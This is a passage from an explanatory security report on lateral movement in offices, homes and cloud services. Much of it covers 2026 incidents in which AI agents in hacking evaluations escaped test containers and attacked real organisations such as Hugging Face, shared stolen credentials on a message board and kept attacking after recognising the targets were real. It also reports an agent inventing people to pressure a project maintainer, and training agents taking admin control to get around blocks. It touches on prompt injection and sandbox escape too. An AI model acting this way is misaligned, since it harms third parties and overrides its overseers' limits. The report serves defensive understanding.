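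A bigger problem is that investigators see only the intrusions serious enough for organisations to call them in. Suppose intruders gain a foothold on 500 flat networks and 500 segmented ones, and organisations call in investigators for 100 of the flat networks and 20 of the segmented ones. Segmentation has cut the rate of serious intrusions from 20% to 4%, but the investigators see only the 120 serious cases, of which 83% come from flat networks. They would see the same 83% if segmentation made no difference and five-sixths of all networks were flat.

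One of Sophos's most prominent findings is that multifactor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, was missing or incomplete in 59% of its cases. This suggests that the measure protects organisations only if the share is lower among comparable organisations that nobody broke into. Sophos doesn't have such a comparison group.

The median intrusion lasted two days before detection among customers Sophos already monitored, compared with five among those who called for help. This is what one would expect if monitoring catches intrusions earlier. Including the monitored customers also helps a little by bringing some smaller cases into the data. But organisations that pay for monitoring may be more careful in other ways, and neither group includes incidents that never raise an alarm.

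Some conclusions don't depend on the networks missing from these records. Several companies with different customers found that intruders often move with valid logins and ordinary remote-access tools, and the CISA red team did the same, so the evidence for this is strong. Intruders can also reach a second machine in well under an hour. Shared administrator passwords, credentials stored in plain text and loose rules between network zones all occur in real organisations, including one where a search found no intruder.

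The records can't show what share of all footholds lead to lateral movement, or how much a given barrier lowers that share. Calculating the share would require the total number of footholds, including those that led no further. So neither the 66% nor the 30.6% is the chance that an intruder on the example office's network would move laterally.

### Movement through cloud accounts

Many intruders never need to cross the office network, which is the strongest evidence against relying on network barriers. About 35% of Palo Alto Networks' cases involved cloud systems or software as a service (SaaS), which is software that a supplier runs online. SaaS data was relevant to 23% of cases in 2025, up from 6% in 2022, though part of this rise may reflect organisations moving more of their work online.

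In one of these cases, the victim had connected a sales tool, Salesloft Drift, to its customer records at Salesforce. Intruders obtained the tool's tokens and read the records directly, through a connection that looked like normal automated traffic. Both services were outside the victim's building, so this traffic never passed through the victim's firewall. The tokens' permissions were the boundary that failed. Narrower permissions would have limited what the intruders could read, and cancelling the tokens would have shut them out. A later review found nearly 100 other services with access to the same Salesforce account, many of them unused or set up by people who had since left.

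Attackers can also move laterally between accounts within a single cloud service. In one case Sophos describes, a criminal tricked several employees into entering their passwords and approving a login prompt. The criminal then placed a malicious document in one employee's online storage and emailed it to colleagues from that employee's real address, which gave access to more accounts. Nearly a week later, the criminal sent a third round of phishing emails from another employee's account. The organisation had been slow to reset the stolen credentials, and a session that an employee had approved in the first round still worked. The attempts reached more than a fifth of the staff before Sophos's team stopped them. Ending the stolen sessions on the first day would have made a difference, as would a login method that doesn't work on a fake page, but a VLAN would not.

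Intruders got in through software exploits in only 6% of Mandiant's cloud cases, compared with 32% of all its investigations. Voice phishing was the most common way in (23%), followed by compromised suppliers (17%) and stolen credentials (16%). Since few of these intruders needed a software flaw, what they could reach depended largely on the permissions of the account they took over.

Those permissions are often too broad, although the most striking statistic overstates the problem. Palo Alto Networks examined more than 680,000 cloud identities, which include users, roles and automated services, and found excessive permissions on 99% of them. Its definition of excessive included permissions that had gone unused for 60 days, so a bookkeeper's permission to close the annual accounts could count as excessive for most of the year.

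Intruders still go through the office network as well as cloud accounts. Of the same company's cases, 61% involved PCs or other endpoints, 50% involved the network, and 20% involved the narrower category of cloud infrastructure. Many intrusions involved more than one of these.

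## What is known about home networks

No organisation collects records of home intrusions as Sophos and Mandiant do for companies. Families rarely hire investigators, and a television or printer keeps few logs. So there are no breakout times for homes, and no figure for how often an intruder moves from the first device to a second. The evidence consists of studies that measure how home devices behave, research on malware that infects them in large numbers, and a few cases that a company or regulator has traced.

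### What devices reveal on the local network

The most detailed measurements come from *In the Room Where It Happens* (Girish, Hu and colleagues, 2023). The researchers put 93 smart devices, including cameras, speakers, televisions and plugs, in a lab laid out like a studio apartment. They recorded the traffic between the devices during use and over five days when nobody entered, and scanned each device for open ports, the numbered points at which it accepts connections. They also tested 2,335 Android apps on the same network and analysed traffic records that volunteers shared from 13,487 devices in 3,893 homes.

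The scans found open ports on 61 of the 93 devices, and some of these devices didn't require a password. One camera let anyone on the network view its pictures, and the researchers' scanner retrieved one, along with a list of the camera's user accounts. TP-Link's smart plugs and bulbs sent the home's latitude and longitude to any device that sent the right query. Earlier researchers had shown that TP-Link devices accept commands without a login.

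Other manufacturers were more careful. Amazon's Echo speakers exchange digital certificates before they share data with each other. *An Analysis of Home IoT Network Traffic and Behaviour* (2018) describes a simpler safeguard on the Hue Bridge, a controller for smart lights. The bridge registers a new device only after someone presses a button on it, which neither a remote intruder nor an agent can do.

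Many devices also announce themselves to the whole network so that phones and speakers can find them. The announcements can include the model, the software version and a name such as "Jane Doe's Kitchen Homepod". In 2,814 of the volunteers' homes, devices gave out a long identifying code, and in 94% of those homes the codes distinguished the household from all the others. An intruder can use the same announcements to decide which device to attack first. Some phone apps already collect the announcements. A third-party component in one prize-game app sent a message to every possible address on the local network.

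These results show that ordinary shops sell devices without effective access control on the local network, but they don't show how many homes have one. The lab's proportions depend on which devices the researchers bought, and some of those devices may have lacked the latest updates. The volunteers' records show what devices announced on the network, but don't show whether they would accept commands from an unknown sender. The median volunteer home had only three smart devices.

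Later work has added ways to recognise devices that don't announce themselves. *A Comprehensive Survey on Smart Home IoT Fingerprinting* (2025) reviews methods that infer a device's type and model from features such as the size and timing of its messages. One method needed five seconds of traffic to tell smart devices from other computers. An intruder would first need to be able to see the traffic, for example by controlling the router, so announcements are probably an easier way to identify devices for someone who controls only the agent's computer.

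### Kimwolf and the way around the router

Kimwolf is a botnet, a large set of hijacked devices under one group's control. Its operators flood websites with traffic until the sites fail, and rent out the infected devices' internet connections. Krebs on Security (2026) reported on 2 January that the botnet had spread to devices whose owners could reasonably assume a home router was protecting them.

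It spread through residential proxies. A proxy company sells the use of other people's home connections, so that its customers' requests seem to come from ordinary households. The proxy software often comes hidden in a phone app or game, or preinstalled on an unofficial Android TV box. It opens a connection from the home to the company. When a customer sends a request, the company passes it along that connection, and the device in the home carries it out.

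Because this connection starts inside the home, the router's firewall allows it. The home then depends on the proxy company to refuse requests for addresses on the home network. Most companies had a rule against such requests, but Kimwolf's operators found a way past it and could send requests to the proxy device itself or to other devices on that network.

Many of those devices shipped with a diagnostic mode switched on that gives full control to anyone who connects, without a password. In *A Broken System Fueling Botnets*, Synthient, a startup that tracks proxy services, examined the devices on offer from IPIDEA, a very large Chinese proxy provider. Of the Android devices it found exposed there, 67% needed no login. Kimwolf typically found and infected a vulnerable device within minutes of its joining the proxy pool.

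Synthient estimates that Kimwolf infected more than 2 million devices, although it saw about 12 million internet addresses a week. Internet providers change a home's address from time to time, so one device can appear under several. XLab, a Chinese security firm quoted by Krebs on Security, counted 2.7 million addresses and estimated 1.8 to 2 million devices. Two-thirds of the infections were on TV boxes, and digital photo frames were another common target.

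Some of the requests Synthient captured were aimed at the device running the proxy software, and its total of 2 million doesn't separate those devices from their neighbours, so it can't be read as a count of lateral movement. But neighbouring devices were reachable. Spur, a company that identifies proxy traffic, tested IPIDEA and its resellers and confirmed that they gave unfiltered access to the local network.

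Krebs on Security illustrates the danger with a guest whose phone contains a hidden proxy app. After the guest spends a few days on the family's Wi-Fi, a photo frame and a TV box are infected. A guest Wi-Fi network is supposed to prevent this, though it has flaws too. The family would probably notice nothing, since few people can record their network's traffic and interpret it. Guests and employees connect their phones to office networks as well. Infoblox's *Kimwolf Howls from Inside the Enterprise* reports that nearly 25% of the security company's cloud customers had looked up Kimwolf's domains. Those lookups suggest a scan from inside the network, but a scan fails if it finds nothing vulnerable.

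IPIDEA closed the gap on 28 December 2025, and dozens of other proxy providers did the same after Synthient's research. In March 2026, investigators seized infrastructure behind Kimwolf and three other botnets, which together had infected more than 3 million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*. By November, Kimwolf had split into much smaller pieces.

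The supply of badly protected devices has outlasted it. Krebs on Security's *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (2026) reports that in July the FBI seized hundreds of domains belonging to NetNut, a proxy service that researchers had linked to a different botnet of at least two million devices. On 2 November, Google announced that it and its partners had dismantled a botnet of more than 1.3 million TV boxes. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) explains that the manufacturer had arranged for the malware to load when the owner first switched the box on. Such a box gives attackers a foothold in the home network without their having to break in. Synthient advises wiping or destroying infected boxes.

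An agent's computer, like a proxy device, is already behind the home's router. Kimwolf shows that outsiders will use that position on a huge scale when they can get it. It is weaker evidence that they will look for a family's documents, because the income Synthient traced came from installing apps, selling bandwidth and selling attacks. However, Synthient expects criminals to become more interested in using proxies to reach sensitive information.

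### The LastPass engineer's home computer

LastPass sells a password manager, a program that stores a person's logins in an encrypted vault opened with one master password. In 2022 an intruder reached the company's own secrets through an employee's home. The company's chief executive described the intrusion in March 2023 in *Security Incident Update and Recommended Actions* (Toubba, 2023).

The intruder first took over a LastPass software engineer's company laptop and copied source code, technical documents and some internal secrets from a development system. LastPass declared the incident closed, but later learned that the intruder had used the stolen information to target a senior engineer who helped run the company's systems. According to another company statement, quoted by Computer Weekly, this engineer was one of only four people with the keys to the company's cloud storage. The intruder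 exploited a flaw in media software on the engineer's home computer and installed malware that recorded the master password as the engineer typed it.

That password opened both the engineer's personal vault and the business one, according to the ICO (2025), the UK's data protection regulator. LastPass also required a second login factor, but the intruder got past it with a cookie that marked the computer as a trusted device. The business vault held the keys to the cloud storage, where the intruder copied a backup of all customers' vaults. The most sensitive entries were still encrypted under each customer's master password, but website addresses were not.

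The intruder moved from the home computer to the business vault, and from the vault to the cloud backups. Neither step depended on an open path between devices in the engineer's home, so dividing up the home network would not have stopped the intruder from using the captured password. Using two master passwords would have helped only if the engineer never typed the business one on that computer. Keeping the business vault off the home computer altogether would have been more reliable.

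ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) treats the use of personal devices and the linking of the two vaults as separate failings. The regulator fined LastPass £1,228,283 over the breach, which exposed the data of 1,631,410 customers in the UK. By the end of 2024, LastPass had given all staff company-owned mobile devices and barred them from using personal devices for work without explicit approval. The first intrusion began on a company laptop, so company ownership doesn't make a machine safe, but it makes it easier to keep work credentials away from whatever a household installs.

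The losses may have continued for years. US investigators have linked later cryptocurrency thefts to the breach, although LastPass told Krebs on Security (2025) that it had seen no definitive proof.

This is one case, and the intruder chose the engineer deliberately, so it is weak evidence of how often intruders reach employers through home computers. The same link could easily form by accident in the example home. If the parent signs in to work email on the agent's computer and stays signed in, an intruder on that computer can get into the email account without reaching the work laptop.

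### What browsers now block

Websites have long been able to reach devices behind a home router through a visitor's browser. Code on a web page can make the browser send a request to the router or printer. The device receives the request from inside the home and may act on it. This is a form of cross-site request forgery.

In June 2025, Google announced that Chrome would ask users for permission when a site tries to connect to their local network. The prompt is meant to prevent such attacks on routers and to make it harder for sites to identify a household by its devices (Chrome for Developers, 2025). It became standard in Chrome 142, released on 28 October 2025, and Esri's *What to know about new permission prompt for Google Chrome 142* (2025) notes that Microsoft's Edge has it from version 143.

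The protection depends on people refusing requests they don't understand, but some legitimate services need users to accept. Okta's *Chrome device permissions* tells users to select Allow so that the company's login software works. Someone who has learned at work to accept the prompt may well accept it at home from a site with no good reason to ask.

The restriction makes almost no difference to an agent with a command shell. Chrome applies it only to requests that websites make within the browser. A program started from the shell connects without going through Chrome, so no prompt appears. An agent that works through Chrome is somewhat more constrained, but if it controls the mouse and keyboard, it may be able to click Allow itself. It can also type the printer's address into the address bar, which the restriction doesn't cover because the request doesn't come from a website.

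A hostile site could even use the agent to get around Chrome's permission prompt. Chrome may stop the page from contacting the camera, but the page can still contain text telling the agent to contact it. If this prompt injection succeeds, the agent makes the connection from the shell. On phones, Girish and colleagues found that an iPhone app needed the user's consent to contact local devices, while their test app on Android 13 could discover them without asking. Phone permissions don't restrict programs on the agent's computer.

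### Which of the 12 devices are exposed

The table assumes that four of the 12 devices in the example home are phones. It shows how the 11 devices other than the agent's computer would probably respond to that computer on a flat network. The entries are judgements based on these findings and on how such products usually work, and individual models differ.

| Device | Accepts a local connection without a password? | What an intruder would gain |
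|---|---|---|
| Printer | Usually, at least to print | Perhaps recent scans |
| Camera | Some models do | Pictures of the home |
| Television | Often, to play video from a phone | Perhaps streaming accounts |
| Storage box | No, but the agent has its password | The family's files |
| Work laptop | Rarely | The employer's accounts |
| Four phones and a tablet | Rarely | Email, banking apps and login codes |
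| Games console | Rarely | A shop account, perhaps with a saved card |

The devices most likely to let an intruder in mostly hold little of value, with the camera as the main exception. A break-in to the storage box would do the most harm, and buying a better printer or television would not reduce that risk. Giving the agent a separate login that opens only the folder for bills and school letters would reduce it a great deal.

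A device with nothing worth stealing can still be useful to an intruder. If the family uses an unofficial Android box instead of the television's built-in apps, an intruder on the agent's computer may be able to take full control of the box. The intruder would then still have access to the home network after the family reinstalled the agent's computer.

A TV box that arrives infected can also try to connect to the agent's computer, where a misconfigured web interface could expose the agent's stored credentials. The family can check for this by opening the interface's address on a phone connected to the same Wi-Fi. If the page loads without a login, the TV box can load it too.

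## What AI agents have done after gaining a foothold

An outsider can take over a self-hosted agent through its control panel, its add-ons or the material it reads. Jamieson O'Reilly has warned about exposed OpenClaw control panels, and Microsoft has warned about malicious OpenClaw add-ons, called skills. CVE-2026-25253, a flaw that OpenClaw's developers fixed in late January 2026, put owners at risk even if they had kept the panel off the internet. If an owner clicked a malicious link, their browser could send the panel's access token to an attacker, who could then control the agent.

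No update can fix prompt injection in the same way, so the risk depends on how often it succeeds. A success rate per attempt understates the risk to an agent that reads email every day. If one hostile message in 200 works, and each has the same independent chance, an outsider who sends 100 has a 39% chance of at least one success. Sending another email costs almost nothing, and the owner can't easily limit how many arrive.

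In the best-documented agent incidents of 2026, however, testers supplied the foothold, and no outsider took over an agent. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, were each measuring how well models can hack. They gave agents a practice target and a confined computer to work from, and some of the agents went on from this foothold to attack real organisations.

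### From a test container to Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to find and exploit a software flaw. Each agent worked in its own container without direct internet access. In its technical report, OpenAI describes how agents got from there into the production systems (the ones that serve real users) of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

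A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, took part in a test configuration.

By 8 July 2026, agents could reach the internet through an internal server that supplied them with software packages. They worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. On 10 July, one of them found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset. The tokens were valid, so the agent could log in as those users and upload data without an exploit.

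Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that caused a Hugging Face worker, a machine that processes datasets, to reveal its settings, including a credential for the production systems. At 16:07 UTC, a different kind of malicious dataset made a worker run an agent's command for the first time. Agents eventually ran commands on 41 workers.

Hugging Face groups its machines into clusters, each managed by control software called Kubernetes. From one worker, an agent gained full control of the physical or virtual machine the worker ran on. An agent also used a worker's service account, the identity its software runs under, to read a stored secret belonging to the tool that manages access to the clusters. With that secret, it could list about 54 possible destinations and see a cluster's inventory as an administrator would. Early on 12 July, agents created their own privileged programs in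 other clusters. According to OpenAI, they went from running code on a single worker to administrative and host-level access on several clusters in under 13 hours.

The agents also collected cloud credentials, messaging tokens and a key to the company's private network, and downloaded four private code repositories. On 13 July, an agent made a change in one private repository and proposed merging it, but nobody did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

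The agents exploited software flaws to get onto the first worker. After that, they relied heavily on credentials that the workers held or could read, much as the intruders in the office example did. If the worker's service account had been unable to read the access tool's secret, the agents could not have used this route to reach the other clusters.

One agent, using GPT-5.6 Sol, did run into a limit of this kind. It had obtained temporary credentials for the machine a worker was running on. These let it read information about that machine and the worker, but Kubernetes refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. The refusal was automatic and didn't depend on anyone noticing the agent. However, the limit applied only to those credentials, and other agents held broader ones.

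### How the agents shared what they found

The containers were meant to isolate the agents, but many agents could write to the same package server. They left notes there for one another, which grew into a message board. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that used the board between 7 and 13 July, of which 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that investigated the incident with the AI evaluation group METR. Their evidence suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

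Agents shared stolen credentials on the board. One agent posted the 14 user tokens it had found, another posted the first production credential it had extracted, and agents working on unrelated tasks then used them. Stopping one container would have left hundreds of other agents using the credentials.

An earlier version of the board had relied on OpenAI giving many agents the same package-server login, much like an office where every PC has the same administrator password. OpenAI removed the shared login from new runs on 5 and 6 July, but agents could still reach the server over the network, and by 8 July they had found another way to leave messages on it.

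### The alerts at OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI had a warning two weeks before the attack. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged something scanning the research network for open ports. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

Agents had given themselves administrator rights on that server the day before. The server failed under the heavy use on 4 July, and staff investigating on 5 July found the unauthorised accounts. They took the server offline, rebuilt it and fixed the flaws they knew of. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day through a previously unknown flaw.

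The monitoring tool had worked in June, but people misjudged the alert. CISA's red team met a similarly slow response in the test the agency described in November 2024. A rule that any scan from a test machine stops the run would have ended this one even if nobody understood what the agents were doing.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its alert system, which uses a language model to sort security signals, linked several that pointed to a break-in. When the company disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not yet know whose agents were responsible. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face's analysis found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, an average of roughly five a minute.

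Much of this happened over a weekend. The ransomware groups in Sophos's data seem to prefer quiet hours, but there is no sign that the agents chose when to act. If an agent works continuously, most of its activity will fall outside office hours. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an alert about unusual account activity in OpenAI's systems led staff to another ExploitGym run. They began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July, nine days after the first command ran on a worker, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in its own clean-up, which helped connect the two investigations.

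OpenAI had switched off several safeguards to measure what the models could do. The agents ran without its production classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous hacking requests. They also ran without the system prompts (standing instructions) that OpenAI gives its products, and without "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen.

### Six runs at Anthropic

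After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic searched its own hacking tests for similar cases. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covers 141,006 runs in which an agent could have obtained internet access. In six of them, one of Anthropic's Claude models broke into a real organisation's systems. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counts three incidents.

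The agents reached the internet without having to break out of the test environment. The environment belonged to Irregular, an outside firm, and a misunderstanding between the two companies had left its machines connected. The agents had been told that they had no internet access and that everything was a simulation, so they treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise, at least at first.

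In the four related runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the practice target, found the real company and attacked it. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but carried on.

Claude Mythos 5 caused the second incident by publishing a malicious software package under a name that the fictional company had instructed its staff to install. The package was public for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's malware scanner, which held logins to other systems even though its job was to handle dangerous files. The agent used those credentials to move laterally into more of the security company's infrastructure. Without them, it could not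 have gone further from the scanner.

In the third incident, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's internet-facing application, partly by using credentials from an exposed page meant for developers. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

In all three incidents, the agents exploited basic weaknesses, such as weak passwords and services that required no login, rather than complex flaws. Blocking internet access from the test machines would have prevented all three. Someone would probably have caught the mistake by trying to open an outside website from one of the machines before the first run. A family or office can run the same check on an agent's computer.

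Anthropic had turned off the classifiers and monitoring that it normally uses against misuse, but the models still had their safety training. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and found all three incidents by the next day, although the earliest dated from April. The first two organisations it reached had noticed nothing. The public package registry's security system removed the malicious package, but only after other systems had run it.

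### Ten runs at the AI Security Institute

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times in July 2026, with seven models on two practice networks. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it disabled the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 of the runs, agents went outside the limits of the test and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations.

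The behaviour varied by model. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). AISI recorded none in the other 44 runs. These numbers are small, and some runs contained faulty instructions that made the task look impossible without breaking the rules. In other runs, though, the agent went outside the task even though it had everything it needed to solve it properly.

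In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained the project, but the volunteer refused the code. One agent also left public notes with accounts and files for others to reuse, and later agents found and used them.

The agents worked inside virtual machines and didn't try to break out or attack AISI's systems. The virtual machines protected AISI but not anyone else on the internet. Allowing the machines to connect only to an approved list of addresses for tools would have stopped most of this activity, though not misuse of approved sites that accept uploads or messages.

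On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The behaviour had begun on 25 July, so it went unnoticed for up to three days. AISI had no monitoring designed to track the agents' actions in real time.

AISI's rate of 10 runs in 122 isn't comparable with Anthropic's six in 141,006 (about one in 23,500), and neither gives the chance that an office agent will attack something. Every AISI run had open internet access and used one of two difficult exercises. Anthropic's total covers a much larger collection of tests in which access was possible, and the company doesn't say how many runs met the conditions that led to the break-ins. Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, while AISI also counted attempts.

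### Tests on networks of several machines

Controlled tests are a better guide than incidents to how often agents fail, since incidents come to light because an agent made some progress. In *Autonomous Adversary*, Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) gave agents access to one machine on a small Windows office network and measured how far they could get from there.

In the first scenario, an administrator was still logged in to the machine the agent controlled. The agent had to obtain the administrator's credential, use it to reach another machine and read a protected file. In the second, longer scenario, the agent had to find a password in an archive, reuse it on another machine and then exploit a shared folder with loose permissions to reach the login server.

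Some agents received an expert's step-by-step plan, some wrote a plan and followed it, and some worked alone. A second copy of the same model judged whether each step had succeeded. The researchers checked those judgments by hand for the runs with an expert's plan.

| Model | First scenario, expert's plan | First scenario, alone | Second scenario, expert's plan | Second scenario, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
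| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 steps | 16 of 20 | 6 of 10 steps | 10 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 5 of 20 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9 of 9 | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 3 of 16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 of 9 | 4 of 11 | 4 of 10 | 3 of 11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 of 9 | – | – | – |

These are each model's best runs, so a typical run would have gone worse. An agent working alone wrote its own list of steps, which makes its score hard to compare with the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of its 20 steps in the first scenario but never reached the protected file. With the expert's plan, the three successful models took 17 to 33 minutes.

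Agents often failed when they had to obtain or use a credential. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 couldn't find the administrator's credential and tried a password it had used earlier on another machine. The machines had separate passwords, so the attempt failed and the run ended there. In another run, Claude Opus 4.5 failed to obtain the credential but found another way to read the protected file.

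All five models date from 2025, and newer ones do much better. AISI tests agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. One range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines in four sections, and an attack on it takes 32 steps. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. In AISI tests from May 2026, a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in six of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of 10 attempts.

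Both ranges were small, undefended networks, and the agent started with access to them. After Mythos Preview's first success, AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. AISI then built harder ranges with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

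The hardest test so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers didn't plant a route for the agent to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, because an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards.

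The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. However, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup error gave the model a head start and no security team was watching. The result is therefore less informative about a large company, which might have noticed and responded. The example home and office, like the test network, have no security team.

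### Agents compared with human intruders

The agents used the same kinds of weakness that CISA's testers and the commercial investigators found in organisations attacked by people: tokens left in public, secrets stored where a worker could read them, weak passwords, and accounts with more rights than they needed. OpenAI calls the incident a critical shift in security but concludes that limited permissions, network segmentation and strong authentication remain as important as before, and that no single control is enough.

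Nothing suggests that the agents moved faster than skilled criminals. CrowdStrike's average breakout time for human attackers is 29 minutes. The agents at Hugging Face took almost two hours to get from the first command on one worker to confirmed control of several. That isn't directly comparable, because they used the same flaw on each worker, which isn't quite lateral movement. The 13 hours they took to get administrative access on several clusters isn't comparable either, because it covers much more than a breakout.

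Persistence is a clearer difference. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Some of those 198 may be impossible, but OpenAI found that agents rarely gave up on them. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, which suggests that agents used the board mostly when they couldn't solve a task the intended way. The longer an agent could work on a task, the more likely it was to join the discussion.

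Agents can also try many routes at once. Hundreds worked on Hugging Face simultaneously, and each could build on what others had found. Adding an agent takes only computing time, while a criminal group would have to recruit and pay more people. In a separate project, AISI had models look for weaknesses in a shared computing system. For less than £150, one model found a chain of five steps that would let an ordinary user reach other users' work. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

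AI agents can keep searching for a way through a network long after most human intruders would give up, which weakens some defences more than others. A long or obscure route used to offer some protection because few intruders would spend days looking for it, but an agent may well find it. Repeated attempts won't get an agent past a firewall rule that blocks a connection, or let it use a credential for an action the credential doesn't permit, unless it finds a flaw in the software enforcing the restriction. Defenders can also have an agent search their own network for routes before an intruder does.

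The agents' motives also differed from those of criminals, who choose victims who can pay. The agents took code, benchmark files and credentials because these might help with a test. Even when Mythos 5 tried and failed to obtain money, it was to pay for a phone number so that it could register an account and publish its package. An agent may go wherever seems likely to have something useful for its task; Hugging Face became a target because it seemed likely to have the answers.

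### What hacking tests say about an office assistant

These incidents are poor evidence of how often an ordinary assistant would attack its owner's network. Unlike an assistant that files invoices, the agents were told to hack a practice target. They also ran without several safeguards and sometimes faced tasks with no legitimate solution. The main model involved at OpenAI was never for sale, and AISI sees no clear indication of similar activity outside tests.

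OpenAI's records include two cases that didn't begin with a hacking task. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. After working on the problem for a long time, it tried to get past the block by exploiting the package server, but failed. In another training task, an agent had to set a particular time for a post on a practice social media site that offered no way to do so. The agent discovered that its browser ran with full administrator rights, used those rights to take control of the machine, and changed the time.

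Both were training runs, and OpenAI says that training rewarded successes such as the altered time, which can make the behaviour more common. They still resemble office work more closely than ExploitGym does. For example, a supplier might put its invoices behind a login that the office agent doesn't have, while the shared mailbox contains a colleague's password for that site. An agent told to fetch the invoices could use that password against its owner's wishes, without being told to hack and without a sophisticated exploit.

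Production safeguards should make this less likely. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. The rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's production software and instructions. It also fell more than a hundredfold in preliminary experiments with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI also ran auto-review on records from the incident, and it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

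These are large effects, but the company was testing its own products and describes what the safeguards "can" achieve. The number of failures that remain also depends on how often runs went wrong before. If five runs in 100 went wrong without the safeguards, a hundredfold reduction would leave one in 2,000. Few families would ever see a failure at that rate, but a million runs would still produce about 500. METR and Redwood Research did not assess the safeguards, which were outside the scope of their investigation.

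Hugging Face's experience gives some outside evidence that production safeguards block attack material. When its staff tried to analyse the intrusion with commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The refusals show that the filters react to obvious attack commands, but not that they would detect an assistant using a colleague's valid password.

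A self-hosted agent may not have the safeguards that OpenAI tested. The ChatGPT and Codex figures don't automatically apply to OpenClaw, which surrounds the model with its own software and instructions. If the owner connects OpenClaw to a commercial model, the provider's classifiers may still screen the requests. But no provider monitors an open-weight model running on the owner's computer, and the model's built-in safeguards may offer little protection. Such safeguards did little to impede AISI's hacking tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI found these models four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability.

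## Virtual machines and containers: how they confine an agent and how they fail

An owner who can't rely on a model's safeguards can still limit what the agent's code can access by running it in a sandbox, a confined environment for code. Most agent sandboxes are virtual machines or containers. Code escapes the sandbox when it gains control of the host, the machine the sandbox runs on.

Suppose the family in the example home also banks on the agent's computer, so they run the agent in a VM. An intruder who takes over the agent gets the email session and the storage box's password, because both are inside the VM. The banking sessions are on the host, so the intruder can reach them only by escaping the VM or by using a connection between the VM and the host that the family left open.

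### How a VM gets memory, disk space and network access

Code in a VM runs directly on the computer's processor, but in a restricted mode. The VM's operating system behaves as if it had a whole computer, while the hypervisor keeps control of the real hardware.

When a program in the VM requests memory, the VM's operating system allocates some of the memory the VM appears to have. The processor translates each address in that memory into a location in the host's real memory, using a table that only the hypervisor can change. If the table has no entry for an address, the processor pauses the VM and transfers control to the hypervisor, which supplies memory or denies the request. The table omits host memory not assigned to the VM, so code in the VM has no address for it.

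The VM's disk is usually one large file on the host. To save a document, the VM's operating system sends a write request to what looks like a disk controller. A program on the host receives the request, works out which part of the file it refers to, and writes the data there. Likewise, the VM passes network data to a virtual network card, and a program on the host sends it out through the real one.

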